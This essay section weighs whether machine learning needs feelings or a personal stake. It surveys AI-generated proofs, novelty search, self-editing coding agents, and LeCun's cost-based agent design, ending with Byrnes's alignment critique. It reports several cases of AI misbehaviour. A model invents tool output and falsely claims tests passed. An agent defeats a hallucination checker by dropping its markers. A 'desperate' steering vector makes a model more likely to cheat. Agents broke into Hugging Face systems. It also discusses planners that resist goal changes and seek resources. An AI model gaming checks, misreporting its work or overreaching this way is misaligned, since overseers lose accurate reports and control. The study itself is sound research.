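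Anthropic followed on 2 December with an answer to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space in a regular way. In a space with finitely many dimensions and complex numbers as coordinates, every operator keeps the points of some line on that line. Mathematicians had long asked whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions, where lengths and angles still make sense. Claude, Anthropic's model, constructed an operator for which it does not. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) independently rebuilt the Lean proof, which three separate proof checkers accepted, and confirmed that the formal statement matched the original problem.

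These results come close to meeting Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-ended learning, which requires products that are both new to an observer and instructive. The proofs were new to specialists, and there is evidence that people can learn from them. The mathematician Cătălin Badea soon published an explanation of Claude's operator for human readers. After an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026, mathematicians built on the work in at least five papers, listed in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

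A proof shows what a model can do after training, but a model could solve hundreds of problems without learning anything from one that helps with the next. Hughes and colleagues' definition also requires the novelty to continue indefinitely, which a few months of results can't show. And people still chose which problems were worth working on, including the wave-focusing problem given to OpenAI's model.

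The companies have mostly kept secret how they trained these models. For its October release, OpenAI disclosed the computing power it used per result, the number of problems it tried, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. Leech and colleagues add that OpenAI published its instructions to the model for only those ten, and they object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces". The announcement doesn't describe the model's training data or rewards. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* attributes OpenAI's September result on the equations of fluid flow to 10,000 agents running on an advanced model that isn't publicly available.

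Anthropic credits the invariant subspace proof to an internal research version of Claude. In a different project, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic describes the model used in that project as "general-purpose" and roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. This description suggests that Anthropic didn't build the model only for mathematics, but it doesn't indicate what Anthropic rewarded the model for.

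The technology site TechSpot connects OpenAI's results with a wider effort to train models on tasks with clear pass-or-fail signals. The connection is plausible, since Lean could score a proof much as DeepSeek's program scored an answer, but it is TechSpot's interpretation, not something OpenAI disclosed.

The two main pieces of evidence against the stake claim therefore have different weaknesses. DeepSeek documented R1-Zero's training well, but the model's best-known results are in a school contest. The proofs of late 2026 are far more impressive, but outsiders can't check what the training contained. Nothing the companies have published about the proofs mentions bodily needs or a signal of the model's own condition. Since training on checkable answers had already taken R1-Zero a long way, someone who thinks a hidden ingredient of that kind explains the proofs would need a positive reason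 to believe it.

### Values learned from human text

Even if the companies rewarded their models only for correct answers, on Heylighen's account the models had already picked up a sense of what is relevant from human writing. Mathematicians call an approach promising or hopeless, call a lemma useful, and warn students about common mistakes, so a model can learn from their writing which few ideas are worth trying. The final reward may look bare because the models had already gotten most of their guidance from human text.

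R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the AIME problems before DeepSeek gave it any reward. The reward could work only because training on human text had already enabled the model to produce some correct answers. With the group-average method, a model that wrote only random letters would almost never get a correct answer, so all its advantages would be zero and it would never improve.

Some of the proofs rely heavily on earlier work. In August 2026, an unreleased version of Claude improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), the model drew on extensive research by mathematicians over the past decades. Leech and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's October papers, a 199-page proof on the same subject, describes its contribution as making two existing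 methods compatible.

Human mathematicians also build on their predecessors, so this doesn't make the results less real. But it means a weaker version of the stake claim could still be true, one that Heylighen's argument also allowed: something must once have mattered to somebody, though not necessarily to the model.

AlphaZero is a problem even for that version. It took no moves or opinions from people and learned to evaluate positions entirely from its own games. People invented chess and decided that checkmate wins, but that rule is very different from centuries of advice on how to play. But chess is a small world whose rules are fully known. No comparable system has started from random behaviour, without human text, and gone on to prove major theorems. Until one does, nobody can say how much of the recent progress needed inherited human judgement and how much that judgement only sped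 up.

An experiment could help show whether models need human evaluations to keep improving, without starting from random behaviour. Researchers could train two models on the same mathematics, but remove every comment on what is interesting, difficult or promising from one model's text. Both models would then practise with the same checker. If the model trained without the comments improved as far as the other but more slowly, human evaluations would seem to speed up learning without being necessary for it. If it stalled early, they would seem much closer to necessary.

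### Pain and emotion inside language models

Human text also contains many descriptions of pain, fear and pleasure. A language model could have formed internal states that work somewhat like affect, even though nobody designed them. If so, its success would not be a clear case of learning without affect.

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would give up points in a simple game to avoid stipulated pain or gain stipulated pleasure. They asked the models to get as many points as possible. In some versions, they told the model that the option with the most points would also cause it pain. In others, they told it that an option with fewer points would bring pleasure. They varied how intense the pain or pleasure was supposed to be.

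Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one trade-off, mostly choosing points when the stated pain or pleasure was mild and mostly giving them up once it passed a certain level. Llama 3.1 405B responded somewhat to intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at the expense of points at every intensity, and tended to choose points over pleasure.

The trade-offs resemble those of the hermit crabs, which were more likely to stay in a good shell despite a shock. But experimenters actually shocked the crabs, whereas the models only read that pain would follow, and nothing happened to those that chose the painful option. Human writing is full of people who accept a little pain for a reward but not a lot, so a model that predicts human choices well should behave in the same way. The differences between models also make it harder to infer a common underlying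 state, since they may only reflect how each company trained its model to respond to mentions of pain.

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) identified components of a language model that give its text an emotional tone, and showed that adjusting them changes the tone. This explains how a model writes a sad sentence, but doesn't show that the model feels sad.

Anthropic researchers Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found something closer to affect in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, they had the model write stories about characters experiencing 171 emotions and recorded the patterns of activity that went with each one. The patterns also appeared outside the stories. When a user described taking increasing doses of a painkiller, the pattern for "afraid" grew stronger as the dose became dangerous.

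The researchers then strengthened the pattern for "desperate", which made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks that it couldn't complete honestly. Strengthening the pattern for "calm" made cheating less likely. The patterns therefore influence the model's behavior and don't just reflect the text it processes. Sofroniew and colleagues call them functional emotions but don't conclude that the model feels anything.

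It is less clear that the patterns are about the model, because they also respond to the emotions of users and of characters in a story. An "afraid" signal that becomes active because a user is in danger doesn't mark the model's own condition as bad. The signal might come closer to doing so when the model is failing at a programming task, but the failure is in the program and leaves the model intact.

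A state that steers behaviour is also different from a signal that drives learning. The pattern for "desperate" changes what the model writes next without changing the model's connections. In R1-Zero's training, the checker's scores determined which answers became more likely. The formula for the advantage contains only those scores, not any emotional pattern inside the model, though such a pattern could influence which answers the model wrote and the checker scored. If desperation led the model to cheat and the checker didn't detect it, training would make both the cheating and the pattern behind it more common. The reward would then be shaping the emotion-like state, the reverse of what happens when pain teaches an animal to avoid a stove.

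An emotion-like state could still help within a single long attempt. A model that detects that its proof has stalled can switch to another approach, as R1-Zero seemed to do when it wrote "wait". Sutskever attributed this role to emotion, but a plain value function like AlphaZero's could also fill it.

Researchers could test how much these states contribute by suppressing the emotional patterns throughout training. They would train three copies of a model like R1-Zero with the same questions and scores, leaving one intact. Every time the other two answered, the researchers would remove the emotional patterns from one and an equal number of unrelated patterns from the other. The latter would serve as a control, because almost any interference can make a model worse. If the copy without emotional patterns improved as much as the control, it would be hard to argue that hidden affect had driven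 the improvement. If it fell well behind, affect-like states would matter for learning in language models, though perhaps only because those models learned to reason from people who had feelings.

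## Programs that improve by seeking novelty and rewriting themselves

AlphaZero and R1-Zero improved greatly with only a score as feedback, but people had decided in advance what counted as a good result. Open-ended learning has to continue after any particular result is reached, and curiosity and boredom seem to help animals do this. Researchers have tried to keep programs learning without building in anything like a feeling. Some drop the goal and reward whatever is new, while others let a program rewrite its own code and keep the versions that work.

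### When a reward for progress gets in the way

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) used evolutionary search to improve small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through two mazes. The robot could sense walls and the direction of the goal. In the ordinary version of the search, a network scored higher the closer its robot ended up to the goal. But in the harder maze, dead ends ran towards the goal, and the search had to pass through lower-scoring positions to find the real route.

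Suppose a dead end stops 3 units from the goal, while the first stretch of the real route ends 14 units away. A search that scores networks by how close they bring a robot to the goal keeps those that steer it into the dead end and discards those that start along the real route. Small changes to the networks it keeps don't bring the robot any closer, so the search gets stuck. Computer scientists call a score like this *deceptive*.

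Novelty search ignores the goal. It keeps an archive of places where earlier robots ended up, and scores each new robot by

novelty = (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_k²) / k

where the d's are the distances from the robot's final position to the k nearest positions in the archive and the current population. With k at 3, a robot that stops in a crowded dead end, 1, 1 and 2 units from its neighbours, scores 2. A robot that stops in an empty corridor, 9, 10 and 11 units from its neighbours, scores about 101 and is much more likely to become a parent. As more robots reach the corridor, it stops earning high scores and the search moves on.

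Lehman and Stanley also tried choosing parents at random. The number of successful runs, out of 40, was:

| Basis for choosing parents | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Random numbers | 21 | 4 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 tries on average and the search for the goal about 56,000.

The bottom row tests the evaluation claim, because scrambling the scores makes selection random. Success fell sharply without a ranking, which supports the claim. The harder maze also shows that a sensible-looking ranking can work no better than random numbers.

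Feelings that track progress could mislead an animal in the same way. Ackley and Littman's simulated agents, for example, learned from a rating that could rise as they approached a plant. If a wall blocked their way to the plant, such a rating would teach them to stand at the wall. The novelty score doesn't measure progress toward a goal. It isn't affect-like feedback either, because it compares a robot's final position with those of other robots, regardless of whether the robot is in good condition.

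Novelty search also worked on a two-legged walking robot. A score for distance favours the robot that falls furthest forward, which may be a bad start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards falling in new ways, and once those run out, the robot has to stay up for a while to do anything different. Robots selected for novelty covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those selected for distance. The best robot selected for novelty covered 13.7 metres.

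But novelty search depends on a world that limits what can happen. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the harder maze, robots could always stop somewhere new by wandering outside. In this open maze, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and the search for the goal in 2. Even in the closed maze, after a robot reaches the goal, novelty search can go on forever producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that people would find this "underwhelming". Novelty search therefore needs a way to distinguish new results that matter from those that don't.

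### A coding agent that edits itself

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would help. Such proofs are out of reach for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their agent consists of a language model, which stays the same throughout, and the code around it, including its instructions, its tools and the order in which it does things. At the start it could only run commands and view or overwrite whole files. The system then repeats five steps:

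1. It chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well enough.
5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

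The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where s is the share of tasks the agent solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solved 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solved 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to build on the weaker agent. This second factor works somewhat like curiosity, though no agent in the archive has to be curious.

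After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from Python projects, rose from 20% to 50%. An open-source agent designed by people solved 51% of the same tasks. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves tools for viewing part of a file and replacing a single passage, and learned to make several attempts and have a language model pick the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

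The second model could see the hidden tests for the tasks that the parent had failed, so it might have passed on answers. Zhang and colleagues looked for this and found no sign of it. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent that evolved on Polyglot, which is good evidence that it had learned something general. The evidence that the changes carry over to other language models is more mixed. The changes made on SWE-bench raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19% to 59.5%, but those made on Polyglot raised its Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

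Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so improvements in coding didn't improve the editing. Another had no archive and always built on the latest agent that could still edit code. A third kept the archive but always chose the best agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
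| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The starting scores were 20% and 14%, so more than half of the gain came without the editor improving itself. The full system also cost about twice as much to run on SWE-bench as either of the first two reduced versions, so extra spending may explain part of its lead.

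An agent that edits itself has something to lose, because a bad edit can destroy its ability to make further edits. Only 51.3% of the full system's children on SWE-bench could still edit code. Man and colleagues require this kind of danger for a real stake. But the archive protects the system, because the parent is still available after a bad edit. Without an archive, any damage short of losing the ability to edit was passed on to later agents, and the system made almost no progress. Always choosing the best agent restored the protection without much exploration, and accounted for well over half of the difference on both benchmarks. This is some evidence against the stake claim, since the agents did better when their mistakes did them less harm.

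The system monitors its agents' working order by discarding any child that can't edit code. Scores in coding also partly measure how well an agent can repair and extend itself. But a separate program does the monitoring, and it would work equally well if the archive held something other than agents.

### How one agent defeated a check

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model inside the agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and the tool's output without calling the tool. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed, though it had run none of them.

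To detect this, the team had the agent's code insert markers in the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. An agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding invented output on three tasks, and up to 2 if the model also used real tools every time. The team told the agents not to change the markers and hid the checking code from them.

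Over 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 legitimately, after its ancestors had tried methods such as deleting tool output that no tool had produced. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes. It had stopped writing the markers and recorded tool use in a different format. The checker searched the model's text for the markers, found none and gave full marks, although the model could still invent results as easily as before.

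This is reward hacking, which Zhang and colleagues call "objective hacking". It doesn't require an intention to cheat, because a format change that accidentally stops the checker from working scores as well as a deliberate one. Such hacking was more common when agents could read the checking code, but hiding the code didn't eliminate it.

The agent was in much the same position as Brand's patient Charles, who could unplug the wire that gave him shocks, because the check depended on something the agent could change. A pain signal written into the same code would have been just as easy to change. The obvious remedy is to move the markers to a part of the system that agents can't edit, which doesn't involve making the signal unpleasant.

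### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly changed how agents choose what to edit. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), rates a possible parent by how well its whole line of descendants has done. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept this approach but gave each agent more information by letting it compare its attempts at two different tasks, or its failure at one task with another line's attempt at the same task.

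The researchers ran both systems with the same small language model, the same 200 tests and the same 24 edits. For the last two rows of the table, they took agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them on unfamiliar collections of tasks.

| Tasks | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
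| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The lead on SWE-bench is three tasks, and Liu and colleagues say that the expense limited how often they could repeat the experiment. The result on Polyglot is more convincing, because removing either kind of comparison lowered the score to below 80%. The agents improved faster because they got more information out of each failure, not because failure had worse consequences for them.

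The starting agent in this experiment already solved more SWE-bench tasks than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent had. Much of the progress between the two systems therefore seems to have come from better language models, which neither system could rewrite.

Jenny Zhang, who led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, went on to make the improvement procedure itself editable. In the original system, the step that proposed each change was fixed and suited only to programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, combined that step with the rest of the agent in one program that could rewrite all of it. On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the old one, rising from 8.4% to 26.7%. The team also gave it two other jobs. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and the other was to write reward functions that would train a simulated four-legged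 robot. The median scores over five runs were:

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The zeros exaggerate the difference. The starting agent scored zero on papers because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing in the right format would get about half of these yes-or-no decisions right. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted one could also be due to chance. But the robot task did test generality, because agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward and then had to write one for raising the robot's body as high as possible. The full system's agents almost always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted system's agents often wrote rewards that only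 made it stand tall.

Without being prompted, the agents added some features to themselves that resemble a sense of how things are going. One wrote a tracker that subtracts the average of its older scores from the average of its recent ones, so a rise from 0.55 to 0.60 gives +0.05. Another kept notes in a text file, including one that its judgement of papers had gone "backwards" after it overcorrected, and consulted them before the next edit. These features come close to affect-like feedback, since they track whether the system's performance is improving or declining and change what it does next. Sutskever suggested that emotion does a similar job in people.

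These habits carried over to a new subject. The team stopped changing the evolved improvement procedure and applied it to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. It raised the score from 0 to 0.63 in 50 rounds, while the original procedure made no progress in that time. After 200 rounds of full self-improvement, agents that started with the evolved procedure scored 0.64 and those that didn't scored 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The evolved procedure made improvement faster but didn't clearly lead to a higher final score.

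### Who decides what is better

None of these systems has needs of its own, but people's needs and interests shape them in several ways. Tasks in SWE-bench come from problems that people reported in real software. The paper decisions reflect what human reviewers liked. Even in novelty search, Lehman and Stanley chose to describe each robot by where it stopped. When they described it only by its distance from the goal, so that robots in quite different places counted as the same, the number of successful runs in the harder maze fell from 39 out of 40 to 11.

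OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), a method that Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune developed with Lehman and Stanley, addresses worthless novelty more directly. It uses a language model in place of human judgement about what is worth trying next. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might have learned to chop one carrot. Chopping two carrots, or chopping one slightly to the left, would be new, and a simple measure of novelty could reward such variations forever. A language model trained on a lot of text about cooking would probably pick a more interesting task, such as making soup.

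According to Hughes and colleagues, one main reason to combine language models with open-ended search is that the models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text. This extends Heylighen's argument that language models get their sense of relevance from people. If an agent can use human judgments of what is boring, it doesn't need boredom of its own.

So OMNI relies on valence from people and doesn't show that open-ended learning could have started without it. But part of this dependence comes from the standard researchers apply. Hughes and colleagues define what is interesting as whatever the observer chooses to learn about, and for AI research they give priority to human observers. To meet this standard, a system has to produce what people find interesting, so human interests must enter somewhere, whether through the designer, the tasks or the training text.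 Biological evolution, by contrast, produced endless novelty for billions of years before anyone existed to find it interesting.

A program also doesn't need to feel anything to borrow people's judgments about what is interesting. A librarian with no interest in gardening can recommend good gardening books by noticing which ones gardeners return to. Borrowed judgment works less well in areas nobody has explored. A language model choosing experiments in a new branch of chemistry can draw only on what people found promising in the old ones, and it might steer the search away from something valuable that looks dull.

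### Whether curiosity has to be built in

The scoring in novelty search explicitly favors novelty. In *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*, Gwern argues that designers don't need to build in such a preference, because ordinary training for reward will produce curiosity where it is useful. Curiosity is useful only when the world is somewhat unpredictable but doesn't change so fast that discoveries are soon out of date. The agent must also be able to remember and use what it finds, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of exploring. Plants meet few of these conditions and aren't curious. The young have more time than the old to benefit from discoveries, which would explain why they are more curious.

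Gwern says much the same about play. A kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat could start with a network that is already trained and adjust to its new body within seconds or minutes.

Programs that share their experience may need even less curiosity. A designer could give each robot in a large fleet a different theory of the world and have it act on that theory until it succeeds or is destroyed. Although no robot would try an alternative to its own theory, the fleet as a whole would explore very efficiently. Novelty search already works somewhat like this. Each robot drives where its network sends it, and only the program that compares the robots' final positions selects for novelty.

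This is a good argument that curiosity needn't be a separate drive, but Gwern offers no experiment that tests it, and the deceptive maze suggests a limit. Training can strengthen curiosity only if exploring sometimes leads to reward. In the harder maze, a search that rewarded closeness to the goal almost never found the way out, so it had little chance to learn that exploring helps. An agent trained on thousands of other mazes might already have the habit of exploring. But someone would first have to supply mazes in which exploring led to reward sooner, and that choice would partly substitute for a built-in drive.

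The argument also relies on failure doing no lasting harm. Lehman and Stanley's walking robots were simulated, so they could fall in new ways without being damaged. A real robot with the same preference for novelty would soon break. Similarly, curiosity leads many people who feel no pain to injure themselves. An agent with only one body and one life probably needs something to limit its curiosity, though a penalty for damage might do that without being felt.

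### What stays fixed

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its tools and instructions, but not its language model, its tasks or the rules for choosing parents. The main *Hyperagents* experiments also kept the model, the tasks and the rules for selection and testing fixed. Zhang and colleagues say they haven't shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

A fixed set of tasks limits how much improvement can be measured. The Mendel Gödel Machine scored 93.2% on Polyglot, which left about four of the 60 tasks unsolved. Once an agent solves those, its score can't register any further progress. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues more generally that if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes an agent can reach stays the same, each round of self-modification eventually brings less than the one before. The set of possible changes has to grow, and so do the tests,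 because an agent that optimises against the same tests for long enough starts to fit their peculiarities.

Agents may also level off because they can't reliably judge their own changes. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that current self-improvement "consistently saturates", mainly because internal feedback is unreliable. Models often fail to correct a mistake even when shown where it is, and they can't reliably predict whether a change to themselves will help later. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats valid signals as necessary for reliable self-improvement.

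An agent that has rewritten its editing tool needs to know whether the new tool will cause trouble twenty versions later, and a painful signal would contain no more information about that than a painless one. Someone who thinks agents need affect might still expect pain to help, since an animal can hardly ignore it, but ignoring feedback doesn't seem to be the main difficulty here.

These systems are open-ended for a limited time at most, by Hughes and colleagues' definition. Engineers can learn from the changes the agents made, but many of those changes, such as trying again after a failure, would hardly surprise them. A few dozen rounds on a fixed benchmark also can't show that the novelty would continue. AdA ran out of novelty after about a month because its tasks weren't varied enough and its network wasn't large enough. The known limits on all these systems are ordinary ones like these,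 and none of the experiments points to a missing feeling or need.

*Hyperagents* suggests having the system generate new tasks as its abilities grow, and reports early results from letting it change how it chooses parents. If a language model picks the tasks, as in OMNI, the system will depend even more on human judgement learned from text. It could then run for much longer, perhaps long enough to reach problems that nobody has written about. There, the model would have little human interest to copy when judging what is worth doing.

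## LeCun's built-in discomfort signal and the dispute over its safety

An agent that goes beyond what people have written about could judge outcomes partly by its own comfort. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, sketched such an agent in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), while he was chief AI scientist at Meta. The agent has a built-in measure of discomfort with two parts. The *intrinsic cost* is a fixed rule that turns the agent's present situation into a single number, high for something like pain and low for something like pleasure. The *critic* is a trainable network that predicts the future intrinsic cost.

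For a robot, the intrinsic cost would rise with physical overload, dangerous heat or a low battery. These terms are affect-like feedback. LeCun also suggests terms for standing upright, meeting new situations, receiving praise and seeing people happy. Unlike the terms for overload, heat and battery level, a term for other people's happiness doesn't measure how the robot is doing.

### How the agent would decide

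*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) explains how the parts of the design fit together:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor proposes sequences of actions.
3. A world model, learned from experience, predicts where each sequence would lead.
4. The cost module scores the predicted states, and the agent looks for the sequence with the lowest cost.

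Suppose a kitchen robot has 20% charge left and an hour of washing-up to do, which would use another 15%. Its hunger is zero at a charge of 30% or more, and (30 − charge) / 5 below that. Dirty dishes add 2 to its discomfort. The critic has learned that a nearly empty robot sometimes gets stranded before it reaches the charger.

| Plan for the next hour | Hunger afterwards | Dirty dishes | Critic's forecast | Total |
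|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish washing up | 5 | 0 | 8 | 13 |
| Recharge first | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The robot recharges. If only one plate were left, finishing might leave it with 19% charge, a hunger of 2.2 and a forecast of 0.5. These total 2.7, so it would wash the plate before recharging. The same fixed rule produces either choice, depending on the situation.

Unlike most reinforcement learners, this agent is given its cost rule in advance and can calculate how a small change to a plan would alter the predicted discomfort. It can therefore estimate how bad a plan would be without carrying it out. In a burning building, it could predict that a route would lead to suffocation and reject it before running short of air. This warning comes earlier than the argument from timing requires, but it is only as reliable as the agent's world model, whose training may not have included smoke.

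### The equivalent of emotions

LeCun suggests that pain, pleasure and hunger in animals may come from brain structures that work like the intrinsic cost, and that fear and elation may come from structures that, like the critic, anticipate outcomes. He concludes that such agents "will inevitably possess the equivalent of emotions". The technology news site The Decoder reports that he considers emotions an "inseparable component of their design", needed to set goals and understand consequences. Sutskever similarly compared emotions to a value function.

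The conclusion depends on a broad definition of emotion. Any agent that searches for low-cost plans has a cost and some expectation of future costs. AlphaZero, for example, has the result of a game and an estimate of its chances of winning, but few people would call a low estimate fear. The case for something like emotion is stronger for LeCun's robot, because part of its cost depends on its own body. The word "equivalent" leaves open whether the robot would feel anything.

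LeCun's more recent account of planning relies even less on bodily signals. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses an agent that receives a description of a desired state and searches for actions that lead to it. LeCun says that a curious agent should similarly estimate how reliable its predictions are, try actions whose results it is unsure of, and correct its model if it was wrong. He compares this to eight-month-old babies who throw toys from a highchair and watch them fall. An agent could do all of this without any measure of discomfort. The 2022 design therefore illustrates how a machine could use affect-like feedback, but it is weak evidence that a machine needs it.

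### The case for a fixed cost

LeCun also thinks his design would be easier to control than a language model. Developers can train a language model to answer common questions well, but people will always ask unusual ones that the training didn't cover. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design" rather than by fine-tuning, the extra training developers use to correct a finished model.

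LeCun's agent chooses actions by looking for low-cost plans, so a designer can discourage a behaviour by assigning it a high cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* counts both damage to the agent and breaking a hard-coded rule as discomfort. For example, if moving a knife close to a person had a cost of 1,000, saving a few minutes would not make it worthwhile. LeCun insists that the agent must not be able to change the intrinsic cost by learning, because its behaviour could then drift. He wants to rule out the equivalent of Brand's patient Charles being able to unplug his warning signal.

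But the cost isn't completely fixed even in LeCun's design. Another module, the configurator, can adjust it so that the agent behaves differently at different times. This is useful for steering the agent, but it means safety also depends on what controls the configurator.

LeCun, who now chairs the company AMI Labs, remains confident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed the poor design of the sandboxes that should have contained them.

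Later in October, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun said developing AI would be safer than building jets, given proper safety standards. LeCun also argued that because AI improves gradually in many fields, a system able to dominate humanity can't appear suddenly.

Better sandboxes might well have prevented the break-in. But if agents can do exactly what people ask and still attack another company, the request must have left out something important, and someone writing an intrinsic cost could leave out the same thing.

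### Byrnes's objection

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes thinks such omissions are the central problem. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, begins with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that very different goals give a capable planner the same reasons to stay in operation, gather resources and stop people from changing its goals. The argument then runs as follows:

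1. Hunger, pain and curiosity all have this effect. A robot that suspects people may not recharge it has a reason to sweet-talk them, or to secure a supply that doesn't depend on their permission.
2. Removing those three terms isn't enough. The agent may need curiosity in order to learn, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives it similar reasons to seek control.
3. Treating the robot well isn't enough either. It might cooperate only for as long as cooperation served its other goals.
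4. The intrinsic cost therefore needs a term that makes human welfare good in itself.
5. Nobody knows how to write that term.

In his paper, LeCun only briefly hints at the last step, so Byrnes guesses at the details. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze it and put it in the cost module.

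The frozen network could badly misjudge situations unlike those it learned from. Byrnes imagines a robot that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it. They seem happy, they praise the robot and they aren't in pain, so it gets an excellent score. Or the robot could find a video whose strange textures fool the network, and try to watch it forever. The critic is a second source of error, because it has to judge plans unlike anything the agent has tried.

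Planning makes such errors much more likely to matter. Suppose the network wrongly gives a perfect score to one plan in 10,000. An agent that considered a single plan would rarely encounter this error. But if it compared 50,000 plans and chose the one with the highest score, the chance that they included at least one such error would be about 99.3%.

In LeCun's cost function, the terms for a robot's bodily needs are much easier to write than those for human well-being. A voltmeter can measure the robot's battery level, and a force sensor can detect an overload, but no instrument measures whether a person's life is going well. Engineers therefore already know how to build the parts that give the robot interests of its own, but not the part that would make it considerate of people.

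### What the cost module reads

A reader replied in the comments that the cost module takes in the world model's internal description of the situation, not raw sensation such as the pixels of a video. This fits LeCun's paper, in which the module scores states that come from the perception module or the world model. This design could help, because a good world model might distinguish a happy person from a video of one.

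Byrnes agreed that this might make the frozen network's errors less serious, but he saw no reason it would eliminate them, and he noted that the critic would still have to evaluate unfamiliar plans. He also raised two new difficulties. The first is that people would have to label the model's internal states, which they may not be able to understand. For example, if someone feels physically well but is deeply distressed, the right label depends on which of the two the internal state represents.

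The other is that the world model keeps learning, but the intrinsic cost can't change. Suppose one number inside the model rises when a person smiles, and the designers connect the fixed cost to it. After another year of learning, the model may represent people differently, and the same number may rise in response to bright teeth or photographs. The unchanged cost would then reward something other than smiling. Byrnes said he was confused about how the design was supposed to handle this.

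Another commenter proposed training separate networks to translate the model's internal states into ordinary language. The commenter also suggested slowing changes to the most abstract parts of the world model, perhaps so much that those parts barely changed over five years, so that the safety machinery and people's understanding could keep up.

Slowing the changes would make a fixed cost more reliable, but it would also limit an open-ended learner's ability to find better ways of describing the world, which is much of its appeal. A term for human welfare almost certainly faces this conflict, while a battery term doesn't, because a voltmeter can provide the reading without the world model.

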